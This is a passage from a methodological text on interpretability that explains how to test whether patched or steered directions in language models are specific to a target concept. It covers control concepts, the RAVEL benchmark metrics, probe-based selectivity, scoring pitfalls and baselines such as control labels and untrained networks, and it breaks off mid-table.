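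Near controls detect directions that carry the target's whole category. Suppose a subspace carries the identity of a noun. Patching it turns "king" into "queen", so it passes the gender test, and the patch may not affect political prompts. The researcher finds the problem only by testing grammatical number, because the same patch also turns "king" into "kings". Psychologists use near controls for the same reason. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the example that a test for depression should not predict outcomes associated with anxiety equally well.

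The RAVEL benchmark of Huang and colleagues consists of near controls. Each city has six attributes: country, language, latitude, longitude, timezone and continent. The researcher patches the activation at the last token of the city's name and asks about one of the attributes. Every question concerns the same patched activation, so the patch can affect the controls as long as the model reads the attributes from that token. Latitude and longitude also have the same possible answers, so they can be used to test whether a direction carries the answer instead of the concept.

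With these controls, Huang and colleagues found that patching a subspace fitted to a single attribute with distributed alignment search also changed other attributes. Patching the continent subspace changed the timezone 62% of the time. Some pairs, such as country and language, stayed entangled even when the search was designed to separate them. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues use three of the city attributes. Half of their prompts ask about the patched attribute and half about another, so a method that always changed the answer would be wrong on half of them.

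Other designs bring the control even closer to the target. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) pairs each concept with a control concept, such as Paris with Tokyo. The Paris direction has to make words for Paris more likely relative to words for Tokyo, and the Tokyo direction has to do the reverse. A direction that represented only the general concept of a city would fail this test.

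Quirke's controls keep the computation the same and change the wording. In one experiment with a Qwen model, the source prompt asked for times to be added and the base prompt asked for one time to be subtracted from another. Copying an attention head's activation from the source to the base raised the log probability of the source's answer by 1.209. Copying from a source that also asked for subtraction raised it by 1.338, so the head was transferring general information about the prompt rather than the operation "add". A control on an unrelated task would not have separated these two explanations.

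### A competitor as the control

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, formalize this idea as the competing-target test. Their targets are two ethical frameworks: Kantian deontology, where what matters about an act is the rule behind it, and act utilitarianism, where what matters is how much welfare results. They add a steering vector instead of patching.

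To build a vector for an ethical framework, Xu and Sun gave a model the same moral dilemmas with two different instructions. One asked it to apply the framework, and the other asked only for a decision with reasons. The vector came from the difference between the activations. This difference includes both the particular framework and the general request to use an ethical framework, so a vector named "Kantian" might make a model talk more about ethics in general. Comparing it with a random vector wouldn't reveal this, because a random vector doesn't contain the general request. The utilitarian vector does, so Xu and Sun use it as the control.

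They apply both vectors to the same dilemmas and score every response for both frameworks. Another language model gives 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria, and the total divided by six is the framework's score Y. For a target t with competitor c,

specificity(t) = Yₜ(vₜ) − Yₜ(v_c)

where vₜ is the vector built for t and v_c is the vector built for its competitor. Xu and Sun report the average over the two frameworks. If one vector is simply stronger than the other, it raises one framework's specificity and lowers the other's, and averaging removes most of the bias.

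Suppose both scores are 0.50 without steering. The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score to 0.60 and the utilitarian score to 0.58. The utilitarian vector raises the Kantian score to 0.58 and the utilitarian score to 0.59. The Kantian vector appears to work because it raises its own target score by 0.10, but its specificity is only 0.60 − 0.58 = 0.02. The utilitarian vector's specificity is 0.59 − 0.58 = 0.01, so the average is 0.015.

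The next step is to decide whether such a difference is small enough to ignore. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* points out that comparing correlations alone gives no principled threshold. Xu and Sun set a margin of 1/12 (about 0.083) in advance, which is half of one point on their scoring scheme. They then use an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is reliably below the margin. An ordinary significance test checks whether the difference is distinguishable from zero, and it can miss a difference when there is too little data. For equivalence, Xu and Sun required the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval to lie below 1/12 and a second test to give the same result.

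A small difference would also mean little if the scoring couldn't distinguish the frameworks. As a positive control, Xu and Sun told the models in words which framework to use. This raised the target framework's score and lowered its competitor's in all three models. In one dilemma, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can follow school policy or falsify evidence. OLMo-3-7B's unsteered answer scored 0.83 on both frameworks. With the Kantian instruction, its answer scored 1 on the Kantian scale and 0 on the utilitarian one. Steering with either vector left both scores at 0.83.

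On eight dilemmas that Xu and Sun held out when constructing the vectors, every tested combination of construction method and positive strength fell below the margin in all three models, and the highest upper bound was 0.05. At the greater strength, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced identical text in 5 to 31% of cases, depending on the model, so no scoring scheme could find a difference in those cases. The main setting gave the same result on 24 further dilemmas.

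However, these vectors had small effects overall. The total change in the two scores was below 1/12 in 14 of the 15 cases where Xu and Sun examined it, so any specific effect could only be small. This makes the results with stronger vectors and a second pair of concepts important. Xu and Sun built vectors in the same way for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, and applied both pairs at twice their natural length (the average difference between the activations under the two instructions).

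| | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks, instruction in words | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Frameworks, vectors at twice natural length | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Tones, instruction in words | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Tones, vectors at twice natural length | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The tone vectors passed the margin in every model, and a second scoring model gave the same result, so the procedure can detect a specific vector. The framework vectors passed the margin only in OLMo. Both of them lowered the utilitarian score there, the Kantian vector by more, and the quality of the text fell.

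The geometry of the vectors helps explain the difference. Any two vectors can be split into a shared part, (v_K + v_U)/2, and a specific part, (v_K − v_U)/2, which one vector adds and the other subtracts. If the vectors have equal length and cosine similarity c, the specific part makes up (1 − c)/2 of each vector's squared length. This share was only 5 to 8% for the framework vectors, which had cosines of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 25 to 40% for the tone vectors, which had cosines of 0.2 to 0.5. Xu and Sun found that the frameworks' shared part closely matched the effect of an instruction to apply some unnamed ethical framework.

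These percentages don't apply directly to patching. Adding the Kantian vector always adds the shared part, but a patch moves the base only by its difference from the source. If the source prompt asks for Kantian reasoning and the base prompt for utilitarian reasoning, both contain the general request, so it cancels out and the test misses a direction that carries the request as well as the framework. With a neutral base prompt, the request doesn't cancel, and the patch transfers it.

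The same design works when the control is a competing concept. A researcher can fit one direction to the target and another to its competitor by the same method, patch along each between the same inputs, and score both concepts on every output. A successful patch along the target's direction should leave an ordinary control's score unchanged, but it may lower a competitor's score, because a response that relies on one framework often relies less on the other.

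Xu and Sun also ran a full-vector patch, which shows why the patching site has to be checked. They replaced the activation at the last token of the neutral prompt with its value under the framework instruction, first at layer 20 and then at every layer. Even patching every layer recovered at most 0.02 of the written instruction's effect, and the patches for the two frameworks often produced identical text. They conclude that the instruction acts from its own token positions. A low patching score for a single direction at the last token would therefore not have been evidence that the direction was precise.

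### How many controls, and when to fix them

*Criterion I3 — Specificity* requires at least one control, with its score reported next to the target's. A study without a control must state that it hasn't established specificity. But one control covers only one concept, and it is hard to guess where a direction will leak. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) studied models in which a router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks. It promoted the routing path of each of nine concepts in turn and measured the effect on the words of all nine, so every concept served as a control for the others. The two concepts that steered strongly mostly affected their own words, while weaker ones leaked more. The overlap between two concepts' paths did not predict the leakage.

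For a single direction, a reasonable plan is one distant control and at least two near ones, including one that shares the target's answer words. A subspace with many dimensions has room for more concepts and needs more controls of both kinds. For a gender direction in GPT-J, the list might be:

| Control | Paired prompts | Answers compared | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political side | "A state which is Republican / Democrat is said to be" | red, blue | The direction carries many unrelated differences between inputs |
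| Number | "The king / kings" | is, are | It carries other features of the noun |
| Color | "The color of a flamingo / sapphire is" | pink, blue | It carries the answer word instead of gender |

Using more controls also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each control has an independent 5% chance of exceeding its threshold by luck, at least one of ten will do so 40% of the time. A researcher who calls a direction too broad because one control out of ten exceeded its threshold has to correct for this. The opposite claim, that every control lies below a margin, needs no correction because each control has to pass separately. Xu and Sun note this for their own test.

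The researcher should fix the list of controls, the layer, the token position and the margin before patching along the direction. Otherwise they could easily drop a control that fails or move to a layer where it passes. Wu and colleagues' results show how much the layer and strength can matter. At one hand-picked setting, the share of concepts that passed their test ranged from 25 to 88% across five sizes of the Qwen3 model. When they chose the setting using some concepts and tested it on the others, the range was 71 to 100%. The second analysis also used more concepts, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But a reader who saw only the first would have concluded that some of the models could hardly be steered.

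*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) divides the data into three parts to prevent this kind of search: one for building the method, one for settling remaining choices such as the layer, and one for a single final test. The results of the intervention are never used to choose where to intervene, and failing the final test does not permit trying another method on the same data.

A researcher can still remove an unusable control before the final test, since the checks on unpatched outputs, full-vector patches and combinations of values don't involve the direction. The write-up should list the removed controls with the reason for each, so readers know which concepts were not tested.

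## Running the control patches and scoring selectivity

After choosing the controls, the researcher can run them in two ways. The control-pair test patches between two inputs that differ only in the control concept, and the output should barely change. The mixed-source test patches from a source that differs from the base in many ways, then asks the model about the control concept. The answer should still match the base input. The two tests detect different leaks, so a direction can pass one and fail the other.

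### The control-pair test

Fabien Roger used this test on GPT-J, for example with politics as a control for gender. The procedure is the original patching test with different sentences:

1. Write minimal pairs for the control, such as "A state which is Republican is said to be" and the same prompt with "Democrat".
2. Run both prompts without a patch, and keep the pair only if the outputs clearly differ.
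3. Copy the component along the gender direction from one prompt to the other, at the same layer and token positions as in the gender test.
4. Compute the success rate, then swap source and base and repeat.

In an invented example, "red" has a probability of 60% after "Republican" and 15% after "Democrat", a fourfold difference, or two doublings. If the patch raises the probability of "red" from 15% to 18%, that is about 0.26 of a doubling, so the control's success rate is 0.26 / 2 = 0.13.

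Clipping can hide a control patch's effect, because a patch that lowers "red" from 15% to 5% would score 0. Even without clipping, upward and downward shifts can cancel in the average. Taking the absolute value of each unclipped success rate before averaging counts both as leaks.

By the linear formula given earlier, a control scores high only if its two prompts differ along the direction and moving along the direction affects the control's output. The prompts differ only in the control concept, so a high score means the patch transferred information about that concept.

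The test misses a direction that affects the control concept but doesn't vary with it. In an invented example, the activation has two coordinates. Changing a sentence from masculine to feminine adds (2, −1), and changing it from past to present adds (0, 1). The model computes gender from the first coordinate, and tense from half the first coordinate plus the second. Changing the gender normally has no effect on tense, because (½ × 2) − 1 = 0.

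If we take the first coordinate as the gender direction, it passes the gender test perfectly. Two sentences that differ only in tense have the same first coordinate, so the control score for tense is 0. But a patch from a feminine source to a masculine base adds (2, 0), which raises the tense reading by 1, as much as a real change from past to present does.

Patching takes little compute because each pair requires only one source run, one base run and one patched run. Most of the work is in writing minimal pairs for every control.

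### The mixed-source test

A researcher would have found the problem in the last example by patching from a feminine source and checking the tense of the output. The mixed-source test does this for many controls at once:

1. Choose a base input and write several questions about it, one on the target concept and at least one on each control.
2. Choose a source input that differs from the base in the target, the controls and much else.
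3. Run the source once and save its activation.
4. Patch the direction or subspace from that activation into the base run for each question.
5. Check that the target question now gets the source's answer and that every control question still gets the base's answer.

This test counts any change to the control's answer, whether the direction carried the control's value across or the new target value disturbed the control. The patched answer can help distinguish the two. For example, when a question about the language of Paris is patched from Tokyo, the answer "Japanese" suggests that the patch probably transferred the language, while "Spanish" suggests that it more likely damaged the information.

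Mixed sources can also show that a direction encodes something other than its target. In the addition task described earlier, Mueller and colleagues first patched the whole activation in Llama-3.1 between sums that differed only in whether they carried a one. The patches worked in the middle layers, which suggested that the model represented the carry there. But in those pairs, the carry perfectly predicted the tens digit of the answer. When they drew the source sums at random, so that the answer no longer depended on the carry alone, the patches failed completely. They conclude that the activation probably held the tens digit.

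This method needs no minimal pairs and can reuse one saved source activation for every question. Huang and colleagues report that a thousand patches take 20 seconds on one graphics card, so the 15,000 test pairs for cities in one of their settings would take about five minutes. However, the base must have several properties the model can answer questions about. A city does, but many concepts, such as the sentiment of a sentence, have no ready list of questions.

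The source must also differ from the base in its value for the control concept. If the control is grammatical number and the researcher picks sources at random, about half will have the same number as the base. A patch that copied everything would then leave about half of the control answers unchanged. The researcher should either score only the pairs whose control values differ or report how many control answers a full-vector patch leaves unchanged on the same pairs.

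It is also better for the source sentence not to ask a question. Mueller and colleagues compared sources that asked about another attribute with ordinary Wikipedia sentences that mentioned a city. They found that the Wikipedia sentences were the harder test, and note that using them reduces false positives in which the source's answer happens to match the base's.

### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

Huang and colleagues' RAVEL benchmark uses the mixed-source test. Suppose a researcher thinks a subspace encodes a city's continent. The base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of", and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". The researcher takes the part of the activation inside the subspace at the last token of "Tokyo" and patches it in at the last token of "Paris". If the model now answers "Asia" instead of "Europe", the subspace encodes the continent.

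The researcher then makes the same patch in "People in Paris speak". If the model still outputs "French", the subspace doesn't transfer the language. If it outputs "Japanese", the subspace is too broad.

Let A be the target attribute, E the base entity (Paris) and E′ the source entity (Tokyo), and write A(E) for the value of the attribute for that entity. The scores are:

Cause = share of questions about A that get the answer A(E′)

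Iso = average, over every other attribute A*, of the share of questions about A* that still get the answer A*(E)

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

In an invented example, the patch changes the continent to the source's in 80% of cases, so Cause is 0.80. The patch leaves the base's answer unchanged in 90% of language questions, 80% for country, 95% for latitude, 95% for longitude and 40% for timezone. Iso is the average of these five, 0.80, and Disentangle is also 0.80.

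Huang and colleagues applied this to Llama2-7B in 2024, with 23 attributes of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. They tested each method on entities not used to fit it and, separately, on new prompt templates for the same entities. The table gives results for most of the methods, in percent. The Cause and Iso columns are averages over the five entity types, calculated from results in the paper's appendix. The appendix doesn't break down the full-vector score.

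| Method | Cause, new entities | Iso, new entities | Disentangle, new entities | Cause, new prompts | Iso, new prompts | Disentangle, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-vector patch | – | – | 40.5 | – | – | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 53.1 | 25.8 | 39.5 | 53.8 | 24.4 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 29.2 | 67.9 | 48.6 | 32.0 | 61.6 | 46.8 |
| RLACE | 38.3 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 45.5 | 56.2 | 50.9 |
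| Distributed alignment search | 47.7 | 65.2 | 56.5 | 63.5 | 51.1 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task distributed alignment search | 32.5 | 87.8 | 60.1 | 48.2 | 83.0 | 65.6 |

The baseline for these scores is an intervention that leaves the activation unchanged. It never produces the source's answer and always keeps the base's, so Cause is 0, Iso is 1 and Disentangle is 0.5. In practice, Llama2-7B answered 94 to 97% of the questions correctly without a patch, so the baseline Disentangle score is about 48%. The full-vector patch and principal components scored lower than this, and sparse autoencoders scored about the same.

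A full-vector patch that worked perfectly would also score 50%, with a Cause of 1 and an Iso of 0, but the actual score was about ten points lower. This patch is the same whichever attribute is the target, so twice its score is roughly the share of answers that matched the source plus the share that matched the base. That total was 81% on new entities and 79% on new prompts, so about a fifth of the answers matched neither entity, perhaps because the patch covered only one token in one layer.

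Cause and Iso have to be reported separately because opposite failures can give similar Disentangle scores. For example, neither the principal-components method nor multi-task distributed alignment search isolated the past tense of new verbs. The principal-components method changed nearly everything, with a Cause of 95.3% and an Iso of 4.6%, and its Disentangle score was 50.0%. Multi-task distributed alignment search changed almost nothing, with a Cause of 1.2% and an Iso of 88.4%, and it scored 44.8%.

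The separate figures also show a tradeoff in the best result. The multi-task version, which adds the control questions to the training objective, raised Disentangle by 3.6 points on new entities and 8.3 points on new prompts. All of this gain came from Iso, which rose by 23 and 32 points, while Cause fell by 15 points in both settings. A researcher testing whether a direction is too broad would prefer the multi-task version, but it might not suit someone who needs to change the target reliably.

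Iso also depends on how many values the controls can take. The principal-components patches, which changed most answers, had an average Iso of 4.0% for new verbs and 33.7% for new physical objects. Source and base are more likely to agree by chance on an object's texture, which is either soft or hard, than on a verb's past tense or pronunciation, which almost always differ from verb to verb. This probably explains part of the gap, so Iso scores for different sets of controls aren't directly comparable.

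Later work has reported higher scores on parts of the benchmark. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used the average of Cause and Iso to compare sparse autoencoders on six attributes of cities and Nobel laureates. Its upper reference point, multi-task distributed alignment search trained jointly with a mask that selects dimensions, scored 0.87. *SAEBench* used fewer attributes and a different model, so this figure doesn't measure progress since 2024.

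### Patches that replace half or all of the activation

Huang and colleagues varied the size of each method's subspace from about 1% to about 50% of the available dimensions. Larger subspaces generally scored higher on Cause and lower on Iso.

The full-vector patch is a useful check on whether a test includes effective controls. Half of the questions in Mueller and colleagues' test are about controls, so transferring everything and transferring nothing should both score about 50%. On their three city attributes in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, the full-vector patch scored 45 to 53% averaged over layers, compared with 57 to 75% for distributed alignment search. At the best layer for each, the full-vector patch scored 53 to 62% and distributed alignment search scored 64 to 85%.

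The same full-vector patch did far better on a target without effective controls. In multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues treated the answer letter as one target. The correct result of a patch was then always the source's own answer, and the full-vector patch scored 99 or 100% at its best layer in every model. They point out that it must succeed at the last token of the last layer, where the model produces its answer.

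Another target was the position of the correct option. If the source's correct option is third and its letters differ from the base's, the patched model should give the base's third letter. Copying everything wrongly gives the source's letter. On this target, the full-vector patch reached only 68 to 77% at its best layer in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, but 99% in the smaller Qwen-2.5.

A large patch can have a small effect. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested whether a subspace of Olmo-3-7B's activations encodes the carry when the model writes out four-digit addition column by column. For each base sum, Dalton chose a source sum with the opposite carry into one column, such that swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the base's answer. The other digits served as controls.

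Dalton used a form of distributed alignment search that also learns the size of the subspace. The learned subspace had about half of the 4,096 dimensions. The table shows the results on 64 new pairs for the model after supervised fine-tuning and after all of its later training.

| Measure | After supervised fine-tuning | After all training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dimensions patched | 52.2% | 51.3% |
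| Target digit changed | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| Exact predicted answer | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| All other digits preserved | 62.5% | 90.3% |

In the fully trained model, patches that replaced half the activation left the other digits unchanged 90.3% of the time but changed the target digit only 14.1% of the time. Most of these patches had no visible effect on the answer, so the 90.3% figure doesn't show that the intervention was selective. In the earlier version of the model, the patch changed other digits much more often than the target. Dalton concludes that the intervention doesn't reliably control the carry in either version.

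### Completeness and selectivity measured with probes

The tests so far measure the model's output. Canby and colleagues instead examine the altered activation with independent classifiers, which they call validation probes. This requires labeled examples but no minimal pairs. They trained the validation probes on different data than they used for the probes that guided the interventions. They also balanced the data so that the target and the control were statistically independent, because otherwise a probe for the target could partly rely on the control.

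Their target was the number of the subject in sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where BERT fills in the verb. The control was the number of the noun just before the verb, here "keys". For an intervention that is supposed to give the target a new value,

completeness = 1 − TV(probe's output after the intervention, certainty in the new value)

TV is the total variation distance between two distributions. When there are only two possible values, it is the absolute difference between the probabilities that the distributions assign to either value. If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after an intervention meant to make the subject plural, completeness is 0.9.

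For the control, the probe's output should stay as it was:

selectivity = 1 − TV(probe's output after, probe's output before) / m

Here m is the largest possible change from the starting point, so selectivity runs from 0 to 1. If the control probe gave "plural" a probability of 0.8 before the intervention and 0.5 afterwards, the distance is 0.3 and m is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.8, or about 0.63. Like Iso, Canby and colleagues' selectivity depends only on the control and doesn't compare it with the target.

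They compared six interventions at different strengths. Stronger settings generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity, and no method scored close to 1 on both. The table shows results for four of the methods in BERT's final layer, each at its best setting. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2cs / (c + s), where c is completeness and s is selectivity.

| Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
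|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (moves the activation to the other side of linear classifiers) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (one step along the gradient of a nonlinear probe) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP (removes directions found by repeated linear classifiers) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (removes directions adversarially) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep was the most reliable method in layers 10 to 12, but nonlinear methods such as FGSM did better in layers 1 to 9.

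Choosing the strength with the greatest effect on the model's output would have been a mistake. For FGSM and the other gradient-based methods, BERT's accuracy on verb agreement fell furthest at strengths above the most reliable one, where completeness was nearly perfect but selectivity was much lower.

Probes can pick up information that the later layers don't use, and their scores depend on the type of classifier. When Canby and colleagues replaced their nonlinear validation probes with linear ones, the linear interventions looked less selective, though the overall pattern stayed the same. They tested one small model and two properties with two values each, so the trade-off might be milder or more severe for other models and properties.

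Karvonen and colleagues apply a similar idea to sparse autoencoders in a test called targeted probe perturbation. They zero out the features most relevant to one class, then measure how much accuracy the probe for each class loses. The score is high if only the probe for the targeted class gets worse.

### Difference, ratio and average

Researchers often want one number that summarizes both sides of the test. Let T be the success rate on the target and C the success rate on the control, both between 0 and 1. The obvious summaries are:

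difference = T − C

ratio = T / C

average = (T + (1 − C)) / 2

The average has the same form as Disentangle, with 1 − C in place of Iso. It equals (1 + difference) / 2, so the average and the difference always rank directions in the same order and differ only in scale. The difference is easier to read because a patch that has no effect scores 0 on it, compared with 0.5 on the average.

The table gives scores for four invented directions or subspaces, including the harmonic mean of T and 1 − C, which corresponds to Canby and colleagues' reliability measure.

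| Direction or subspace | T | C | Difference | Ratio | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 8 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Strong but leaky | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 3.8 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Whole activation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Almost inert | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.51 | 0.04 |

The ratio ranks the almost inert direction first, although that direction has practically no effect on the target. The difference and the average don't rank it first, but they score it nearly the same as the whole activation. They also give the narrow direction and the leaky one the same score, even though the leaky one affects the control two and a half times as much.

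Canby and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because it heavily penalizes an intervention that does nothing. It is low whenever either part is low, so it also penalizes patching the whole activation. But a low score doesn't show which of these two failures occurred, and the narrow direction and the leaky one get nearly the same score.

Any single score also sets how much a point of success on the target counts relative to a point of leakage. Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine their benchmark's eight metrics into one score because the weights would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs. The same argument applies to T and C. To claim that a direction is not too broad, a researcher should report T and C separately and require T to exceed a minimum and C to stay below the margin fixed in advance. The researcher should use the difference between them only to rank directions that meet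 both conditions.

### Mistakes that distort the scores

When the leak C is small, the ratio T / C can make a control look much worse or much better than it is. If C for the almost inert direction rose from 0.001 to 0.002, the ratio would fall from 20 to 10, although nothing important had changed.

The success rate also has a denominator: the shift caused by the patch is divided by the difference between the source and base outputs. Suppose a patch moves the log probability of the answer by 0.1 in each of two control pairs. If the source and base differ by 2 in one pair and by 0.05 in the other, the success rates are 0.05 and 2. Their average is about 1.03, which looks like a complete leak. Dividing the sum of the shifts by the sum of the differences instead gives 0.2 / 2.05, or about 0.10. This pooled figure is more stable because pairs with tiny differences have little influence on it.

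Mueller and colleagues use a ratio of the same form to score circuits, which are sets of components that supposedly carry out a task. They prefer it to a difference because it gives 0 and 1 a fixed meaning, but they note that the bounds on the scores aren't known in advance. One score reached 3.03, whereas a circuit that matched the full model at every size would score 1.

Counting answers can miss a partial leak, as it did for the tilted direction described earlier. If a continent patch lowers the probability of "French" from 90% to 55%, "French" is still the most likely answer, so Iso does not change. Researchers who count answers should therefore also report the average shift in log probability.

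Dalton's results show how the size of a shift can differ from a count of changed answers. Dalton replaced the whole activation at the eight tokens before the relevant column and measured how far this moved the model from the original digit toward the digit predicted by the carry swap. On 64 controlled pairs, the average shift was about zero, and no patch produced the complete predicted answer. On 15 pairs from the models' own written solutions, the average shift at the main layer was 0.29 nats (units of natural log probability) for the model after supervised fine-tuning, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.50. This multiplies the odds of the predicted digit by only about 1.3, so it would change few answers, and a count of changed answers could easily have been zero for both sets of pairs.

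Averaging over controls can hide a serious failure on one of them. In the invented continent example, an Iso of 0.80 looks good even though the patch changed the timezone 60% of the time. In Huang and colleagues' real results, the continent subspace from ordinary distributed alignment search changed the timezone 62% of the time, but its Iso was still 67% on new entities and 59% on new prompts.

Adding easy controls raises Iso even when the direction still fails a control. If a direction fails one control completely and leaves four others untouched, Iso is 0.80. Adding fifteen more controls that it leaves untouched raises Iso to 0.95. The researcher should list every control's score and compare the worst one with the margin.

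Averages over targets have the same weakness. Multi-task distributed alignment search had an average Cause score of 32.5% on new entities, but that average includes 57.1% for cities and 8.8% for verbs, so it overstates how well the method works on verbs.

A control score near zero means little without a confidence interval. If none of 20 control answers changes, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of change is still 14%. If none of 300 changes, the limit is 1%. A score can also look more precise than it is. Dalton reports that the other digits survived in 62.5% of cases for the earlier version of the model, but gives no interval. That figure comes from 40 of 64 pairs, so a standard 95% interval runs from about 50% to 73%.

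Huang and colleagues report a single run of each method, so their scores don't measure how much a subspace varies when the search is repeated. Canby and colleagues give standard errors below 0.002, but these are for one small model and a very large test set. An interval computed over test examples also omits variation between searches.

The number of pairs can also overstate the amount of evidence. RAVEL's test on new cities for Llama2-7B draws about 15,000 pairs from roughly 200 cities, so each city appears in dozens of them. If the model represents Paris unusually, every pair with Paris is affected. A bootstrap, which recomputes the score on many random resamples of the data, should therefore resample whole cities instead of single pairs. When the target and control questions use the same cities, the researcher should compute T − C within each resample and take the interval from those differences,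 because separate intervals for T and C ignore the correlation between them.

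## Comparing with directions that should not work

Even if a gender direction affects none of the control concepts, its patching score may come from something other than gender. If the researcher found the direction by searching for a high score, the same search might find a high-scoring direction for almost any pair of words. The layer may also be so sensitive that many different changes push the output the same way. To check, the researcher repeats the patching test with a direction that should not work and compares the scores.

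Tests on control concepts are still needed alongside this comparison, because a direction that carries both gender and tense outperforms a random direction as easily as one that carries gender alone. A direction fails this comparison only if the direction it is compared with also carries whatever produces the effect.

### Control labels

The idea comes from research on probes. A flexible probe can memorize its training examples, so high accuracy may be weak evidence about the activations. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed comparing that accuracy with accuracy on a control task, where the labels are arbitrary, so the probe can only memorize them.

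Arora and colleagues adapted this to patching in CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 tasks on English grammar. In the gender task, a patch should switch the next word between "he" and "she". For the control, they keep the sentences and their masculine and feminine labels, but the patch now has to produce "dog" in place of "he" and "give" in place of "she". These words have nothing to do with gender, so a large effect on them must come from the search method.

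They measure how much the patch changes the odds of the source's word against the base's word:

effect = log(odds after the patch) − log(odds before the patch)

If "he" is four times as likely as "she" before the patch and "she" is four times as likely afterwards, the odds have changed by a factor of 16 and the effect is about 2.8. There is no upper limit. Selectivity in CausalGym has its own definition, which involves no control concepts:

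selectivity = effect on the real words − effect on the control words

Arora and colleagues compute both quantities at many token positions, take the largest value in each layer, and average over layers and tasks. The table shows results for most of their methods on Pythia-6.9b, the largest of the nine models.

| Method | Effect on real words | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 9.95 | 2.48 |
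| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of class means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Clustering into two groups | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| First principal component | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Distributed alignment search had almost three times the effect of the linear probe on the real words, but it scored lower than both the probe and the class means once the control effect was subtracted. It was slightly more selective than the probe in the three smallest models (up to 70 million parameters) and less selective in all the larger ones. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of its advantage comes from using the model's outputs during training. The probe's selectivity is higher than its original effect because some of its patches moved the odds of "dog" and "give" the wrong way, and subtracting a negative effect raises the score.

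The linear formula given earlier shows how a search can produce such an effect with only one direction. Let δ be the difference between the feminine and masculine activations, and let w be the readout for "give" against "dog". A patch along d changes the output by (w·d)(d·δ). If the model doesn't connect gender with these words, w·δ is zero, and patching along δ itself does nothing. But the search can choose a direction halfway between δ and w. With δ = (2, 0) and w = (0, 3), the direction d = (0.71, 0.71) gives d·δ = 1.41 and w·d = 2.12, so the patch changes the output by 3. More generally, the best direction changes it by

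(|w||δ| + w·δ) / 2

where the bars denote length. Even when w·δ is zero, this is half of what the search could achieve if the two vectors pointed the same way. The difference of class means ignores w, so it can't exploit this.

Control labels test the search method more than any particular direction. Distributed alignment search fits one direction for "he" and "she" and another for the control labels "dog" and "give". Success with the second shows that a high score from this method is weak evidence without a control score to compare it with, but it doesn't prove that the first direction carries no gender information. The control should use the same number of dimensions and training examples as the real search, since a larger subspace gives the search more freedom.

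### Untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing about gender, but its activations still differ from one another and it still has readouts for words, so a search can combine these differences and readouts in the same way. Arora and colleagues tested Pythia-1b on two grammatical tasks at different stages of training, and distributed alignment search found effects at every stage, including before training.

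Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, examined an untrained network more closely. Their main experiment used Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, which they prompted to say yes only if a price lay between two given amounts. They hypothesized that the model first computes whether the price is above the lower amount and whether it is below the upper one. They searched for subspaces encoding these two facts with a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how many dimensions each subspace needs. At one promising location, patching gave the predicted answer 83% of the time with the learned rotation and 53% with a random one.

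They then ran the search on the first layer of an untrained LLaMA-7B, which has the same architecture as Alpaca and got almost none of the questions right. Accuracy ranged from 0 to 69%, depending on the token, while always giving the most frequent answer would score 66%. The search had found subspaces that made the network answer "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them. It could also find subspaces that made the network output "dog" and "give".

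The size of the effect therefore depends on what the researcher measures. Moving a random network's probability onto two chosen words is a large change, but it barely helps the network choose the right word. A study that reports only the change in probability should include an untrained network for comparison, and one that reports accuracy should include the score for always giving the most frequent answer.

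New kinds of test prompts separated the two networks much more clearly. The untrained network's accuracy fell to 0% on all of Wu and colleagues' robustness checks, and also when they applied the same subspaces to a second untrained network with different random weights. In Alpaca, a subspace fitted on one price range worked equally well on another, with a best accuracy of about 95%. For the two-fact hypothesis, the best accuracy fell from 86% to 83% when they added irrelevant text before the instructions, and also when they changed the answers from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". New prompts from the original template may not expose a chance alignment, which is a reason to vary the wording and the answers too.

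### Comparison directions ranked by strictness

An untrained network differs from the trained one in nearly every respect, so outperforming it is a weak test. A stricter test compares the tested direction with other directions in the same trained network. A comparison direction is harder to outperform when it shares more with the tested direction, apart from the target concept.

| Comparison direction | How to build it | What a clear win makes unlikely |
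|---|---|---|
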